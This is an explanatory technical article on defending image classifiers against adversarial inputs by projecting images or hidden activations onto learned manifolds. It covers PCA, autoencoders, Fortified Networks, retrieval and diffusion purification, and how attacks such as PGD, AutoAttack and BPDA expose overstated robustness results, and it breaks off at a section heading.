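# Projecting neural activations onto a learned manifold at inference as a defence against adversarial inputs

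## Adversarial inputs, activations and projection onto a learned manifold

An adversarial input is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a neural network gives the wrong answer. In the standard example, an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph of a horse that an image classifier had labelled correctly. A person still sees a horse, but the classifier now labels it "dog". The most widely studied defences change how the network learns. A smaller group leaves the trained weights unchanged and corrects the network's internal numbers while it runs, by moving them toward a surface learned from clean data.

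The network computes those internal numbers in layers. Each layer transforms a vector and passes the result, called its activation for that input, to the next layer. If h₀ is the image and F₁, F₂ and so on are the layers, then hₜ = Fₜ(hₜ₋₁), up to the last layer, whose output holds one score per class. A defence that works on activations adds a step P that moves hₜ toward the learned surface, so the next layer receives P(hₜ) instead of hₜ. This is a test-time defence because P acts while the model is answering. The same network without P is the static model, and the benefit of P is the defended network's improvement over it.

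### The attacker's limit and the two accuracies

Without a limit on the change the contest would be pointless, since the attacker could simply swap the horse for a dog. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, use the definition common in the field. For an image x with correct label y, an attack succeeds if it finds a change δ such that

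the top-scoring class for x + δ is not y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

Epsilon (ε) is the maximum size of the attacker's change, δ. Most results use the ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute entry of δ, with ε = 8/255. This lets the attacker change each colour value of every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, about 3% of the range. Others use the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of δ, often with ε = 0.5. The usual test dataset is CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, such as airplane and truck.

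Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack of a stated size. Evaluators cannot try every permitted δ, so they search for one that causes a misclassification and count the images on which the search fails. This gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, which can be far too high if the search is not thorough.

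Adversarial training is the standard against which researchers judge other defences. It chooses the network's weights to minimise the loss L (the penalty for wrong answers) under the worst permitted change to each image, or min over weights of E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y)]. Each training step attacks the current network, then trains it on the attacked images with their correct labels. The attack usually takes ten steps, so a training iteration needs nine times as much computation as a regular one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Their best model ranks first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. Training it took 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, even though CIFAR-10 images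 are thumbnail-sized. In the same table, an ordinary network scores 94.78% and 0.0%, and the adversarially trained network that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 scores 87.14% and 44.04%. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% with further scaling. They estimate that human accuracy is about the same, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original label. Clean accuracy usually suffers more than the top entry suggests. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture and found a mean loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

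### The manifold hypothesis and the nearest point

If engineers could add a correction to a finished network, they would avoid that training. To correct an activation, P needs an estimate of where it should have been, and the manifold hypothesis provides a basis for one. In *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2022) assume that real data, written as vectors in a space of d dimensions, generally lie on a surface M of fewer dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers, and nearly every such list looks like television static. Photographs of horses occupy only a thin sheet in that space, along which the pose, lighting and background vary. Chen and colleagues extend the assumption to the hidden layers, with a separate surface for the activations at each one.

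Projection replaces an activation by the nearest point on the surface:

P(h) = the point z on M that minimises ½‖h − z‖².

The distance ‖h − P(h)‖ measures how far the activation was from M. If M is closed and bounded, a nearest point always exists, though there may be several. For example, the centre of a circle is equally far from every point on the circle, and a tiny change in h near the centre can move P(h) to the opposite side. A gentler version of the projection moves the activation only part of the way, to h + λ(P(h) − h) with λ between 0 and 1.

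An attacker's change to an activation splits into an off-manifold component, perpendicular to the manifold, and an on-manifold component along it. Full projection onto a flat manifold removes the off-manifold component exactly, and partial projection multiplies it by 1 − λ. Neither changes the on-manifold component, which moves the activation to another point that some clean input might have produced.

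Epsilon limits the change to the image, but P acts on an activation several layers later. The layers in between determine the size and direction of the resulting change in that activation, and an attacker who knows the weights can choose δ so that more of this change lies along the surface.

### Learning the surface from clean activations

The defender does not know M and has to estimate it from the activations that clean training inputs produce.

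Principal component analysis (PCA) fits a flat surface. The defender computes the mean m of the clean activations and the k perpendicular directions in which they vary most, and stores those directions as the columns of a matrix V. The projection is then

P(h) = m + VVᵀ(h − m).

This is the exact nearest point on the fitted surface, and the same small calculation works for every input. The difficulty is choosing k. At k = d, the projection changes nothing. A smaller k removes more of the attacker's change, but it also removes more of the clean activation, because real activations never lie exactly on a flat surface. This loss is one reason these defences reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

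An autoencoder can fit a curved surface. Its encoder E compresses an activation h to a few numbers, and its decoder D expands them back to full size. Training minimises the average of ‖D(E(h)) − h‖² over clean activations, and the outputs that D can produce form the surface. Chen and colleagues use an autoencoder to implement their projection in practice. D(E(h)) is used in place of the nearest point on the surface, which it may not equal. The loss measures only how well the autoencoder reproduces its training activations, so if these never include displaced ones, training doesn't determine where the autoencoder will map a displaced activation.

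A generative model learns the probability distribution of clean activations, and its typical samples serve as the manifold. If the model has a generator G that turns a random vector z into a sample, the defender can search for the z that brings G(z) closest to h and pass G(z) on. Other generative models supply a score s(h), the gradient of the log-probability, which points toward more probable activations. With these models, the defender takes a few steps of the form h ← h + α·s(h), often after adding random noise. Croce and colleagues describe an image version, published by Yoon and colleagues, that takes ten such steps.

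For activations with a Gaussian distribution, the connection to PCA is exact. If noise of variance σ² corrupts a clean activation, the best estimate of the original is found by subtracting the mean, multiplying each principal component by v/(v + σ²), where v is the variance of the clean data in that direction, and adding the mean back. A component keeps about 99% of its value when v is 100 times the noise variance, but only about 1% when v is a hundredth of the noise variance. This kind of model therefore shrinks each component by an amount that depends on its variance, whereas PCA keeps some components whole and discards the rest.

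### A worked example in two dimensions

In *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) proposed an explanation for why an attacker's change would lie off the manifold. A class boundary can separate the classes well on the manifold where the data lie, but it also extends beyond that manifold. If the boundary tilts so that it runs close to the data, a small step off the manifold will cross it.

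In a two-dimensional example, let the manifold be the horizontal axis, so that every clean point has the form (x₁, 0), and let the classifier output the sign of x₁ + 3x₂. On clean points it outputs the sign of x₁, which we take to be correct. The coefficient 3 has no effect on these outputs because x₂ is always zero, so training on clean data gives no reason to change it.

The clean point (1, 0) has a score of 1, and its Euclidean distance to the boundary is 1/√(1² + 3²) = 1/√10, or about 0.32. The shortest change that reaches the boundary is (−0.1, −0.3), most of which is off-manifold. It leads to (0.9, −0.3), where the score is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and any further move in the same direction flips the answer.

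The projection sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, 0), so the defended system classifies by the sign of x₁ alone. The attacked point (0.9, −0.3) goes to (0.9, 0) and gets a score of 0.9, well above zero. To flip the answer, the attacker now has to bring x₁ down to zero, which takes a change of length 1, roughly three times the distance needed without the projection.

The change (−1.1, 0) still works as an attack. It leads to (−0.1, 0), which is already on the axis, so the projection leaves it unchanged. However well the defender has learned this manifold, the projection never removes a change along the axis. Arguably, it shouldn't, since (−0.1, 0) is also what a clean member of the other class looks like. Adversarial images that fool people as well as networks may be a real example of this.

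The gain from projection depends on the tilt. If x₁ + 3x₂ is replaced by x₁ + b·x₂, projection multiplies the distance by √(1 + b²), so there is no gain at b = 0. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt along directions in which the data hardly vary. If the conjecture is right, projection helps least on networks that adversarial training has already made robust.

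Without projection, the classifier is easier to attack in high dimensions. If it has a thousand off-manifold coordinates, each with a weight of 0.1, and the attacker can change every coordinate by up to ε, the attacker can lower the score by ε(1 + 100). An ε of about 0.01 is then enough to flip the answer at a clean point with score 1. After projection, the attacker again needs an ε of 1.

### How to attack a defended network

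Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the basic attack. It starts at the clean image or at a random point close by, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and takes a step that raises the loss. If the step has left the set S of permitted images, the attack returns to the nearest point of S:

x ← Proj_S(x + η·∇L(x)).

Here η is the step size. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry. The projection in the attack's name is onto the set of permitted images, not onto the learned manifold.

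PGD with a badly chosen step size can miss adversarial examples for a weak network and make it look robust. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) therefore built APGD, a version of PGD for which the user sets only the number of iterations. APGD starts with a step size of 2ε and adjusts it at fixed checkpoints, the first after 22% of the iterations. It halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving while the step size stayed the same.

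They changed the loss as well. The usual cross-entropy loss has a gradient close to zero whenever the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, so a network can resist PGD merely because its scores are large. Their alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides the lead of the correct class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

DLR = −(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score),

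where z_y is the score of the correct class. Multiplying every score by ten leaves this quantity as it was.

AutoAttack, the standard bundle of attacks, runs APGD on the cross-entropy loss, APGD on a version of DLR that targets particular wrong classes, an attack called FAB that searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but not its gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, 13 had robust accuracy more than 10% below the reported figure.

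AutoAttack was designed for static models, and adding a projection step changes the evaluation problem. An evaluator can use a transfer attack, which computes the perturbation δ on one model, often the static one, and tries it on the defended one. An adaptive attack instead targets the whole defended system, including the projection P. Adaptive testing usually assumes that the attacker knows every weight, including those of the autoencoder or generative model, and lacks only the state of the random number generator.

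In the two-dimensional example, a transfer test on its own greatly overstates the benefit of projection. The static classifier's gradient points along (1, 3), so an attacker who computes the change on that model pushes along (−1, −3). The projection removes most of that push, and the answer flips only when the change reaches a length of √10, about 3.16. An evaluator would therefore report a tenfold increase in the distance needed to flip the answer, from 0.32 to 3.16. The true increase is about threefold, because an attacker who knows about the projection pushes straight along the axis and needs a length of only 1.

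AutoAttack can add to the error because, by default, it returns the original image whenever it finds no change that fools the model. Croce and colleagues, who re-tested nine published test-time defences, point out that most of the "attacked" images transferred from a robust static model are therefore clean. They advise evaluators to transfer the failed attempts with the highest loss instead.

An adaptive attack normally needs a gradient through P. P may not provide a useful one, because it may contain a step with no derivative, draw random numbers, or repeat a calculation so many times that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found such obfuscated gradients in seven of nine defences from a single conference, and broke six completely and one partially. Signs of obfuscated gradients often appear in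 a paper's own results, such as a one-step attack beating an iterative one, an attack without gradients beating one with them, or a success rate below 100% even when the attacker may change the image without limit.

Their remedy for a step that blocks gradients is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defended network forward exactly as it is and, on the way back, puts a smooth substitute in place of the blocking step. A projection returns something close to its input, so the simplest substitute is the identity function:

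gradient of f(P(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f, taken at the point P(x).

The approximation is crude and can fail, but it is often good enough over many iterations. In the two-dimensional example, the identity gives the attacker the direction (1, 3) again, which is as weak under a Euclidean limit as the transfer attack. The true derivative of the projection gives (1, 0). PCA is a matrix and an autoencoder is usually an ordinary differentiable network, so an evaluator should start with their exact gradients. For projections that run an inner search, Athalye and colleagues give another method. The attacker searches only points already on the manifold, which P returns unchanged, so P can be left out of the calculation. In the example, the attacker moves along the points (z, 0), lowering z from 1 to just below 0.

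In RobustBench's results, whether MeanSparse improves a model's robustness depends on the attack. MeanSparse is an operator that sparsifies a trained network's features around their means. Adding it to the leaderboard's top model raises robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. Under APGD with BPDA, robust accuracy is 73.10%, slightly below that of the same model without the operator. Bunzel uses the AutoAttack results and lists the MeanSparse version as the most robust CIFAR-10 model.

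Testing a randomised defence calls for Expectation over Transformation (EoT). The gradient from one draw of the noise may point almost anywhere, so the attacker averages the gradients from many draws on the same input and follows the result. This is sound because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, but each step of the attack needs as many passes through the network as there are draws. Noise-based defences should be tested this way before their results are ranked. *DIGN* (2026), a noise-based addition to existing robust models, reports 76.11% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, higher than any entry on the RobustBench leaderboard. RobustBench excludes randomised models, so it offers no direct check on this figure.

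### Batch normalisation

Many image classifiers already contain a step that shifts and rescales activations, with no defensive purpose. Batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015 to make training faster, treats each feature of an activation separately. For the values h₁, …, hₙ that one feature takes across the n inputs of a batch, it computes the mean and the variance,

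μ = (1/n) Σ hᵢ and σ² = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ − μ)²,

and replaces each value by

γ · (hᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + c) + β.

The network learns the scale γ and the offset β during training, and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Most texts call this constant ε, but it is unrelated to the attacker's limit. In a convolutional layer, which computes the same feature at every position of an image, the mean and variance are taken over all positions as well as all inputs.

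During training, the layer computes μ and σ² from the current batch and keeps running averages of them. At inference, it normally uses these stored averages, the fixed statistics, for every input, so it applies a constant scaling and shift, and the answer to one input does not depend on any other. Alternatively, the layer can compute μ and σ² from the inputs that the network processes together at inference. With these batch statistics, the same image can get a different activation, and in principle a different answer, depending on which other inputs are in the batch.

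If a feature takes the values 2, 4 and 6 in a batch of three, the batch mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.63. Ignoring γ, β and c, normalising with these batch statistics gives −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Normalising with fixed statistics, say a stored mean of 3 and a stored standard deviation of 2, gives −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. If all three values rise by 1, the batch mean also rises by 1, so batch statistics give the same results as before, while fixed statistics give 0, 1 and 2.

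When a batch contains only one input, the batch statistics come from that input alone. In a fully connected layer, which produces one value per feature for each input, the mean μ then equals the input's own value hᵢ, so hᵢ − μ is zero and the layer outputs β whatever the input was. A convolutional layer can still average over the positions of a single image, but it then normalises that image by its own mean and variance, which may differ greatly from those of a mixed batch.

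## Denoising autoencoders inside the network: Fortified Networks and their image-space predecessors

The first projection defences corrected the image before the network saw it. MagNet (2017) passed each image through an autoencoder. Defense-GAN, which Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa published in 2018, used a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator G, which turns random vectors z into images, and a second network that learns to tell those images from real ones. The defender trains both on clean images and keeps G. To classify an image x, Defense-GAN searches for

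z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖

and gives the classifier G(z*) instead of x. The search takes many steps of gradient descent from several random starting points.

### Two attacks on Defense-GAN

Samangouei and colleagues attacked their own defence, Defense-GAN, by differentiating through the whole search. Even with no limit on how much the image could change, the attack succeeded on only 30% of images for their weakest model and under 5% for their strongest. An attacker with no limit can replace the whole image, so Athalye and colleagues suspected that the low success rates came from useless gradients rather than a robust classifier. They tested Defense-GAN on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, because Samangouei and colleagues had made no claim for CIFAR-10.

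Their first attack assumes a perfect projection, which would leave the generator's own images unchanged, so it searches over z alone:

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖² + c·ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ falls as the classifier moves toward a wrong answer and c sets the balance between the two terms. This succeeded on every image, at under a minute each. The average distortion was 1.46 times what the undefended classifier required. So the generator's manifold contains adversarial examples close to the clean images, and even an ideal projection would only have forced the attacker to change the image by about half as much again.

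These images did not fool the real Defense-GAN. Its search seldom finds the exact nearest point, so it moves even images that G produced, which incidentally disrupts the attack. Athalye and colleagues therefore ran a second attack with BPDA, which replaces the projection's gradient with that of the identity function. This attack cut accuracy to 55% at a normalised distortion of about 0.005. The remaining accuracy is weak evidence for the manifold idea, since a more exact projection would have given lower accuracy.

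PixelDefend, a similar defence with a different generative model, was originally reported to have 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), but BPDA reduced this to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

### Data in separate pieces

The set of a generator's possible outputs can also have the wrong shape. *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha, 2019) considers data whose classes lie on separate surfaces with gaps between them. The usual generator draws z from a single Gaussian, whose support is connected. Since G is continuous, it can stretch and bend this region but cannot split it into separate pieces. If its outputs reach every class, some must also fall in the gaps, where they resemble no real data.

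Their theorem states this precisely using superlevel sets. For a probability density p and a threshold λ, the superlevel set contains every point where p is at least λ. If the gaps between the classes are wide enough relative to the noise in the data, there is a threshold λ* at which the data's superlevel set covers all the class surfaces and each of its connected components contains at most one of them. If z is drawn from a mixture of n Gaussians and the data has more than n separate pieces, the generator's superlevel set at λ* has a different number of connected components from the data's, however the defender trains G. Some point therefore has density at least λ* under the generator but less than λ* under the data. A projection can end at such a point, where the classifier has had little or no training data.

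Jang and colleagues measured the effect on three toy datasets in the plane (two half-moons, three spirals and two concentric circles). They moved clean points a distance of 0.2 straight off the curve and let the defence project them back. With too few Gaussians, the projected points ended up on average 0.65 from the clean points for the half-moons, 1.52 for the spirals and 0.70 for the circles, which is further than the attack had moved them. Using one Gaussian per class and training each class separately reduced the errors to 0.15, 0.44 and 0.18. Part of this improvement probably came from the search, because the improved version also started a search on each piece of the curve, while the ordinary one could start on the wrong piece and get stuck there.

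An autoencoder has the same limitation. Its decoder is continuous, so it maps any connected range of codes to a connected surface, whether the data are images or activations.

### How a fortified layer works

Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2018), in *Fortified Networks*, moved the autoencoder inside the classifier. They used a denoising autoencoder, which receives a vector with added noise and learns to return the vector without it. At a chosen layer k, the network computes its activation hₖ as usual, adds Gaussian noise nₖ, and passes the sum through an encoder Eₖ and a decoder Dₖ. The next layer receives

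Dₖ(Eₖ(hₖ + nₖ))

in place of hₖ. The operation takes one forward pass, with no search, and the defender can apply it at several layers.

Training on noisy vectors addresses a weakness of the plain autoencoder, which never learns what to do with a displaced activation. There is also a theoretical result behind it. If r(h) is the output of an optimally trained denoising autoencoder and σ² is the variance of the noise, then

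(r(h) − h)/σ² → the gradient of log p(h) as σ → 0.

The correction r(h) − h therefore points toward more probable activations, like a step along the score s(h) of a generative model. This may not hold far from the manifold, because small noise rarely moves a training point there. So practitioners also train with large noise, which blurs the learned distribution but gives the autoencoder a useful direction farther out.

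The training loss has four parts:

L = L_c(clean) + L_c(attacked) + λ_rec Σₖ L_rec,k + λ_adv Σₖ L_adv,k.

The two L_c terms are the ordinary classification losses on clean images and on attacked versions of them, so the loss includes adversarial training from the start. The reconstruction loss L_rec,k is the average over a batch of

‖Dₖ(Eₖ(hₖ + nₖ)) − hₖ‖²,

where hₖ comes from a clean image. The adversarial loss L_adv,k uses the activation h̃ₖ that the attacked version of the same image produces:

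‖Dₖ(Eₖ(h̃ₖ + nₖ)) − hₖ‖².

Its target is still the clean activation hₖ, so the autoencoder must do more than project. Projecting to the nearest point on the manifold keeps the on-manifold component of an attack, but an autoencoder trained on pairs of attacked and clean activations can learn to undo some of that component too. Lamb and colleagues give this as a reason for the term. They concede that a network trained with L_rec alone could not stop every attack, since other researchers had constructed adversarial examples that lie exactly on the data manifold.

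Gradient descent trains the weights of the classifier and the autoencoders together. In the direct attacks on MNIST, λ_rec and λ_adv were both 0.01. Because of this joint training, a fortified network differs from a finished classifier with a correction added. The autoencoder acts at inference, but the layers around it have adapted to it, and the surface it learns shifts as the activations change during training. The fair comparison is therefore with an adversarially trained network without autoencoders, which most of the published results use.

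### Why the hidden layers

Lamb and colleagues argue that clean data have a simpler shape in the hidden layers than in the pixels. Classes that interweave in image space lie further apart and on flatter surfaces in the hidden layers, so an autoencoder with a single hidden layer may be enough where an image defence needs a full generative model. The autoencoder also runs in a single pass, which avoids the long searches that make gradients unusable and a defence hard to evaluate.

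The best depth for the autoencoder is less clear. Off-manifold activations are easier to recognise in deeper layers, but by then the attack may already have turned the activation into a normal one for the wrong class. For example, an autoencoder on the final class probabilities could detect only unnatural combinations of probabilities, so it would miss a confident prediction of "dog" for a picture of a horse. Lamb and colleagues therefore recommend fortifying several layers.

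The distance ‖r(h) − h‖ can also serve as a warning signal, because a large value suggests that the input is unlike the training data. In small MNIST networks, Lamb and colleagues divided the total reconstruction error on attacked images by the total on clean ones. As they shrank the autoencoder, this ratio stayed roughly constant in the hidden layers but fell quickly in image space. They saw a related effect in a language model that generated text one character at a time from its own output. Its hidden states drifted, and the reconstruction error rose to 103% of its normal level after 50 characters, 112% after 180 and 134% after 300. Neither experiment involved an attacker who tried to keep the reconstruction error low, so they are stronger evidence that the signal detects accidental drift than that it detects deliberate attacks.

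### The 2018 results

Lamb and colleagues used PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing. Where they report two adversarially trained baselines, the baseline column gives the better one.

| Dataset | Attack | Adversarial training only | With fortified layers |
|---|---|---|---|
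| MNIST | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 96.36% | 97.97% |
| MNIST | PGD, ε = 0.1 | 96.98% | 98.09% |
| MNIST | FGSM, transferred from another model | 93.83% | 97.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 89.10% | 89.86% |
| Fashion-MNIST | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 90.66% | 91.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD, ε = 0.1 | 77.90% | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 79.34% | 81.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 79.57% | 80.47% |

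Fortified Networks reports clean accuracy only for the transfer test on MNIST, where it hardly changed, from 98.95% without the fortified layers to 98.93% with them. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, accuracy under attack was 79.77% with an autoencoder on the image and 81.80% with one in the hidden layers. This is the most direct support for projecting hidden activations instead of the image, though it's a single comparison under a one-step attack.

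Seven of the eight gains are below 2.5 points, and tests with parts of the method removed make them harder to attribute to the manifold. On MNIST under FGSM, accuracy without L_adv was 96.46%, only 0.1 points above the baseline. In the transfer test, a network with the extra layers but neither autoencoder loss reached 96.98%, so about three of the four points came from layers that weren't trained to reconstruct anything. The baseline was also weak. Lamb and colleagues found that adversarial training alone reached 99.2% under FGSM on MNIST when they replaced the network's usual units, which set negative values to zero, with "leaky" units that only shrink them. No fortified network in the table scored that high.

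The direct attacks were adaptive in the basic sense that the attacker had the complete model, including the autoencoders. Lamb and colleagues also checked for obfuscated gradients. On Fashion-MNIST, PGD reduced accuracy to zero once ε was large enough, as it should, and on MNIST the transferred attacks were about as strong as the direct ones. The FGSM figures for CIFAR-10 are still not credible measures of robustness, because an ε of 0.3 lets the attacker change every colour value by 30% of its range, and each network was tested with the same one-step attack it had been trained on.

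The method has no demonstrated benefit without adversarial training. Lamb and colleagues list this among its limitations.

### The 2019 re-test

In *State-Reification Networks*, Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2019) put the idea through harder tests under a new name. They trained every CIFAR-10 network on PGD attacks and placed an autoencoder after each convolutional layer. They also added a control that the 2018 experiments had mostly lacked, a network with as many extra units but no reconstruction loss. At ε = 0.03, the network with autoencoders kept 45.0% accuracy under 7 steps of PGD and 41.5% under 200 steps, compared with 34.2% and 32.2% for the control. The gain was still about nine points under the longer attack.

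The gain was smaller in other settings. A slightly different architecture gained 3.9 points at the same ε, from 35.3% to 39.2%. At ε = 0.3, that architecture scored 9.6% with the autoencoders, about chance for ten classes, whereas the one-step attack of 2018 had left accuracy at 80%. On two stronger networks, with a single autoencoder and 20 steps of PGD, the gains were 1.3 points (37.87% to 39.20%) and 0.8 points (43.28% to 44.06%). Plausibly, the autoencoders mainly helped small networks for which adversarial training had worked poorly, but the two stronger networks also had fewer autoencoders, so the comparison doesn't establish this.

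Lamb and colleagues then varied how the attacker handled the autoencoders, on a third architecture where the control scored 33.4%. Accuracy was 40.1% when the attacker used exact gradients through the autoencoders, and 67.1% when the attacker replaced them with the identity function, as in BPDA. Using only the second attack would have overstated the benefit about fivefold. Switching off the noise during the attack lowered accuracy to 38.2%, so about two of the 6.7 points gained came from the noise weakening the attack. Lamb and colleagues did not average gradients over many draws of the noise, and AutoAttack did not yet exist.

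### Projection onto neighbouring examples

Instead of training a model of the surface, a defender can build a small patch of it for each input from stored examples. Zhao and Cho (2018), in *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, do this in four steps:

1. A fixed, pretrained network computes features of the input x, and a search engine returns the K stored training images with the closest features, x₁ to x_K.
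2. The classifier's own feature layers φ compute an activation for x and for each neighbour.
3. A learned matrix U gives each neighbour a score βₖ = φ(xₖ)ᵀUφ(x), and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights αₖ that add up to 1.
4. The remaining layers receive P(x) = Σₖ αₖφ(xₖ).

P(x) always lies in the convex hull of the neighbours' activations, the set of all their weighted averages. The input's own activation affects only the weights and never reaches the final layers. Training chooses U to give accurate classifications rather than to make P(x) the nearest point of the hull, because finding that point for every input would be too slow. Each hull is local, so it includes points between two classes only when the neighbours come from both.

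Zhao and Cho added "local mixup" to defend against on-manifold attacks. They take a randomly weighted average of the neighbours' activations, average the labels with the same weights, and train the classifier to predict the averaged label. This should make its output change gradually across the hull, leaving fewer regions inside the hull where it is wrong.

The defence considerably reduced accuracy on clean images. With ten neighbours and local mixup, accuracy fell from 85.15% to 80.80% on CIFAR-10 and from 95.48% to 92.49% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of photographs, top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest scores) fell from 88.98% to 77.68%. Using five neighbours instead of ten on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by another five points.

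On CIFAR-10, an iterative version of FGSM reduced accuracy to 2.59% for the ordinary network and 54.36% for the retrieval network. But the average change was only about 2 of the 255 brightness steps, and the ordinary network had no adversarial training. On ImageNet, single-step FGSM reduced top-5 accuracy to 15% for the ordinary network and 20.17% for the retrieval network.

None of the gradient-based tests attacked the whole system. In one scenario, the attacker knew everything except the search engine and its stored images. In the other, the attacker computed the change on the pretrained network that drives the search, then transferred it. Zhao and Cho suggest that the search engine adds robustness against attackers who know the model because it has no derivative, but Athalye and colleagues had warned against this kind of protection in the same year. The Boundary attack provides better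 evidence because it needs only the network's final answers, not gradients. The retrieval network resisted it better than the other four attacks, although the Boundary attack is also one of the less efficient because it uses so little information.

### Image-space projection in 2025

*Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025) returns to the image-space autoencoder and combines it with adversarial training. Li, Yin and colleagues train an autoencoder M on clean images, freeze it and place it in front of the classifier F, then choose F's weights to minimise the loss of F(M(x + δ)) under the worst permitted δ. Their CIFAR-10 autoencoder has three layers with three small filters each, or about 250 trainable parameters, which is very few for describing a manifold of photographs.

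At ε = 8/255, a standard adversarially trained network scored 83.75% on clean images and 48.45% under AutoAttack. With the autoencoder, it scored 82.34% on clean images and 82.20% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack score would beat the best model on RobustBench by more than eight points.

The figure doesn't hold against an informed attacker. Li and colleagues state that the autoencoder must stay hidden, because an attacker who found it could target both networks together and weaken the defence considerably. They propose using decoy autoencoders and keeping replacements in reserve. The usual adaptive test, however, assumes that the attacker knows about the autoencoder.

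The paper's own results support this. Accuracy was lower under single-step FGSM (79.21%) than under the much stronger AutoAttack, which is a standard sign of obfuscated gradients. Attacks transferred from two other networks, made without access to the defended model, cut accuracy to between 61% and 67%. An attacker who knows the model can use those transferred images too, so the model's robust accuracy is at most 61.13%, the lowest of these scores. The network without the autoencoder scored 61.27% under the transferred attack that produced this lowest score.

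### Diffusion purification in 2026

The leading image-space methods now use diffusion models, which learn to remove Gaussian noise of any strength from an image. They rely on the same link between denoising and the score that justifies the denoising autoencoder. The defender adds enough noise to mask the attacker's pattern, removes the noise in many small steps, and passes the cleaned image to an existing classifier. The attack survives if the defender adds too little noise, but adding too much may make the model produce a plausible image of something else.

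*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) uses far more noise than earlier methods and compensates by steering the image back toward the input. It chooses a random target whose distance from the input lies between a minimum and a maximum, and pulls the image toward that target during the early denoising steps. The minimum keeps the method from copying the attack along with the rest of the input. When the pull continued to the last step, robust accuracy fell almost to zero because the model rebuilt the attacker's pattern.

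On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, NADD has 76.23% clean accuracy and 44.23% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The best earlier purifier in the same comparison, by Lee and Kim, scored 70.74% and 42.15%, and the best of four adversarially trained models scored 63.86% and 39.11%. NADD's robust accuracy comes from 512 images and has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so its 2.08-point lead over Lee and Kim could be due to chance. NADD is clearly faster, taking 1.08 seconds per image on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, against 46.98 seconds for Lee and Kim's method, which runs the diffusion model eight times.

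The CIFAR-10 results suggest that 44.23% may be too high. With ε = 8/255 and a mid-sized classifier, NADD scored 71.09% under AutoAttack but only 59.52% under PGD with gradients averaged over 20 draws of the noise. Nguyen and colleagues give only the AutoAttack result for ImageNet. The best adversarially trained model of the same size in their CIFAR-10 comparison scored 66.01% under PGD and 63.38% under AutoAttack, so adversarial training is still ahead when each model is judged by its lower score.

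A defence that acts on activations could easily beat these figures on speed, but would find it hard to match them on accuracy. A fortified layer needs one pass through a small autoencoder, whereas NADD runs a large image model for 29 steps. However, NADD protects a classifier that is already trained, while fortified layers have shown gains only in networks that were also adversarially trained.

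## Closed-loop control: correcting every layer at inference

Fortified layers must be trained together with the classifier. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-Loop Control* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2021) instead corrects the hidden activations of a classifier that is already trained. It treats the network as a dynamical system in which the image is the starting state and each layer moves the state forward one step. An attack disturbs the starting state, and the error can grow from layer to layer. The method adds a controller that measures the state at several layers and pushes it back toward the clean activations.

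In control theory, fixed weights count as open-loop control because they don't change with the current state. A closed-loop controller, such as a thermostat, computes its next action from a measurement. Chen and colleagues took the term "self-healing" from chip design for their 2022 extension of the method. Chip engineers can't predict every manufacturing error, so they add sensors and control circuits that correct errors in the finished chip.

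### What the controller minimises

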